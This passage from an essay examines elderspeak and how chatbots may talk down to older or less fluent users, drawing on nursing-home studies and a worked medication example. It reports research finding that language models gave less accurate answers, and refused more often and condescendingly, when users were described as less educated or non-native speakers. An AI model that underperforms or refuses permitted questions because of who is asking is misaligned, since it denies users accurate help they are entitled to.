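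The same advice favours a rich and varied vocabulary. García notes that healthy older people know more words than younger adults but take longer to process them, and suggests that slower speech may help them more than simpler words. People reading a chatbot's text already set their own pace, so a healthy user's stated age is a poor reason to restrict the vocabulary.

Unfamiliar words are a partial exception. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) cites research suggesting that older adults may find it especially hard to work out a new word's meaning from context. A chatbot can explain the word, for example by telling the tenant that the landlord can't charge for "fair wear and tear, meaning the ordinary ageing of a home that someone lives in".

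Good intentions don't seem to make the unhelpful parts acceptable. Older adults usually find elderspeak patronizing even when they recognise that the younger speaker is trying to help. This seems to conflict with the view that listeners judge an adjustment by its motive. Listeners may also judge what the speaker must believe about them. The 78-year-old tenant could be sure that the chatbot, or the company behind it, meant well, and still resent the belief that a person of that age needs to hear "one little step at a time".

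Some older adults do not resent elderspeak. Patients without cognitive impairment in a rehabilitation hospital preferred exaggerated intonation to normal speech, and nursing home residents in New Zealand thought elderspeak helped them form close relationships with their carers. Older adults also tend to accept it more readily from people they know, but a chatbot that calls a new user "dear" has no existing relationship with that user.

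### Resistance to care in dementia

Researchers have found the most serious consequences of elderspeak among people with dementia, who sometimes resist when carers try to wash, dress or feed them. Williams, Herman and colleagues (2009), in *Elderspeak Communication*, studied 80 videotaped episodes of care with 20 nursing home residents. They coded whether staff were using elderspeak, talking normally or saying nothing, and whether the resident resisted.

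Williams and colleagues found that the probability of residents resisting was 55 percent when staff used elderspeak and 26 percent when they talked normally. It was 36 percent when staff were silent, HealthDay reported when the team presented the results. Staff who said less would therefore probably have done worse than staff who talked to residents as adults.

The study was small and its estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 44 to 66 percent for elderspeak and 12 to 44 percent for normal talk. Pedagogy Education's *Elderspeak Communication*, a summary of the study, notes that staff seldom talked normally and that several residents always resisted or always cooperated. Carers may also have switched to a soothing voice because a resident was becoming upset. The researchers coded the videos frame by frame to see what came first, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't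 rule it out.

*A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to communication training or a control group. After the training, the share of elderspeak fell from 34.6 to 21.0 percent, and resistance to care fell from 35.7 to 20.4 percent. Most of each improvement remained three months later.

The trial shows fairly clearly that staff can learn to use less elderspeak, but not how much of the fall in resistance came from this. In the researchers' statistical model, each one-point drop in elderspeak went with a 0.43-point drop in resistance, so a 13.6-point drop in elderspeak would account for only about 6 points of the 15.3-point drop in resistance. Resistance also fell most among residents who had resisted most at the start, and some of them might have been calmer at the second recording anyway.

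Elderspeak may be so common in hospitals that it is hard to compare encounters with and without it. In *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) observed 88 encounters between nursing staff and patients. Patients rejected care in almost half of them, but staff used some elderspeak in all but three.

Most chatbot users don't have dementia, and chatbots don't provide physical care such as undressing someone. The closest equivalent to resisting care may be ignoring good advice because it sounds condescending. If users do this, condescension could harm their health as well as their feelings, but the nursing home studies can't show whether they do.

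### Language models that talk down to users

In the 2024 paper *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave language models factual questions along with short descriptions of the person asking. When the description presented the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker, the models tended to answer less accurately. In some cases they also refused more often, and some of the refusals were condescending.

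This resembles Kemper's map experiment, since nothing in the question suggested that the user would have trouble with the answer. The consequences are worse in one respect, though, because a nurse who calls a patient "sweetie" usually still brings the right pill, while these users were more likely to get a wrong answer or none.

Fleisig and colleagues, in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied cues in the user's own writing by sending ChatGPT messages in different varieties of English and having native speakers rate the replies. The raters found replies to nonstandard varieties more condescending than replies to standard ones. Many users would prefer that a chatbot not imitate their dialect, but it can still insult them without doing so.

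Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so while the results are evidence that training can produce this behaviour, they are weaker evidence that current chatbots still show it. Newer models might have improved, or they might have become more polite without becoming more accurate for the same users. Researchers should measure accuracy and tone separately to find out which.

Researchers could also extend the test to age and disability by sending a current model the same question about a deposit with four different introductions. The first would give no personal details, and the second would say that the user is 80. The third would say that the user is deaf, which should make no difference to a written answer. The fourth would say that the user has trouble following long instructions, which is a real reason to simplify. A model that simplified as much for the 80-year-old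 as for the fourth user would be responding to a stereotype. Older and deaf people should rate the replies for condescension, and an expert should check them for missing facts.

Users might prefer too much adjustment to too little, as people did with the social robots that Edwards, Edwards and Rijhwani studied. The title of their study begins "When in doubt, lay it out", which is reasonable advice if it means explaining more fully, but not if designers take it as permission for pet names and praise. Favourable ratings also can't show that over-accommodation is harmless, because older listeners in the map studies lost confidence even when they followed the directions correctly.

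### The same medication question at 30 and at 80

Age sometimes matters to the answer, so a chatbot can't avoid condescension just by ignoring it. Suppose a user writes, "I take ramipril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" If the user is 30, a good reply might be:

"Check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure, and taking it with ramipril can harm your kidneys. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is usually a safer choice."

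If the user is 80, the reply should keep all of this and add one sentence: "The risk of kidney damage and stomach bleeding is also higher at your age, so ask before you take even one dose."

A condescending reply to the same user might be: "What a sensible question! We have to be careful with our tablets, don't we? Let's leave the ibuprofen for now, and perhaps someone in the family can ring the doctor for you."

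This reply isn't dangerous, but it is much less useful. It doesn't explain why ibuprofen is a problem or suggest another painkiller for the user's sore knee. It also implies that the user can't make a phone call, even though they were able to type a precise question about two drugs.

| Change for the user of 80 | What might justify it | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the higher risk | The risk really does rise with age | Include it |
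| Using simple sentences | They help readers of any age | Use them at 30 as well |
| Explaining a medical term | The user may not know it | Explain it at 30 as well |
| Saying "we" and "don't we?" | Nothing in the question | Leave it out |
| Praising the question | Nothing in the question | Leave it out |
| Omitting the reason for the advice | An assumption that the user won't follow it | Give the reason |
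| Suggesting that a relative should ring | A need for help, if the user has mentioned one | Leave it out otherwise |

A developer could check a reply by imagining it sent to the 30-year-old user. "We have to be careful with our tablets, don't we?" would sound absurd, and no medical fact makes it acceptable at 80. The sentence about the higher risk would also be out of place at 30, but for a medical reason.

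A test that required identical replies to younger and older users would penalise the chatbot for warning the older user about a greater risk, and would reward it for leaving the warning out. The older user might well find a reply without the warning under-accommodating.

### When users need plain language

One objection is that developers who worry about condescension will make chatbots harder to understand. Many people, some of them old, need plain language, for example because they are ill, tired, new to English or unfamiliar with the subject. García makes a version of this objection, warning that neglecting older people's needs can damage both communication and health. García adds that people with severe dementia may need directive phrasing and an exaggerated tone to hold their attention or prompt them to act, though the same speech would insult a person in the early stages.

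The objection is right about plain language, but it doesn't justify elderspeak. Simpler grammar and fuller explanation helped Kemper and Harden's listeners without any change in tone. A chatbot can write "Take it with food. It can upset your stomach" without adding "sweetie" or "just a little pill". Because clear sentences help most readers, it can also write this way to everyone, which avoids singling anyone out.

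A plain default won't suit every user. A pharmacist asking about ramipril may want the mechanism of the interaction and the relevant kidney tests, but can easily ask for them. A confused user may find it harder to ask for a simpler answer, especially if asking feels like admitting a failing. The older listeners in the map task never asked the young speakers to slow down or repeat anything, though they later reported that they might have misunderstood. The chatbot should therefore not treat silence as proof that a user has understood. It could end a complicated answer to a user of any age by offering to explain any part in more detail.

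Ryan and her colleagues proposed a similar approach for health care in 1995. In their communication enhancement model, a carer who notices signs of age works out what that particular person needs, adjusts to it and keeps reassessing. If the 80-year-old user writes, "I don't understand the bit about kidneys", the chatbot has a good reason to explain that part more simply, but not to simplify the rest or assume that the user's next question will need the same treatment.

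Plain language should also not mean fewer facts. Shaw and Gordon cite a study in which health professionals told older patients less about the sexual side effects of cancer treatment than they told younger ones. A chatbot could make the same kind of omission in respectful prose. Users would be less likely to complain about this than about being called "dear", because they would not know what the chatbot had left out.
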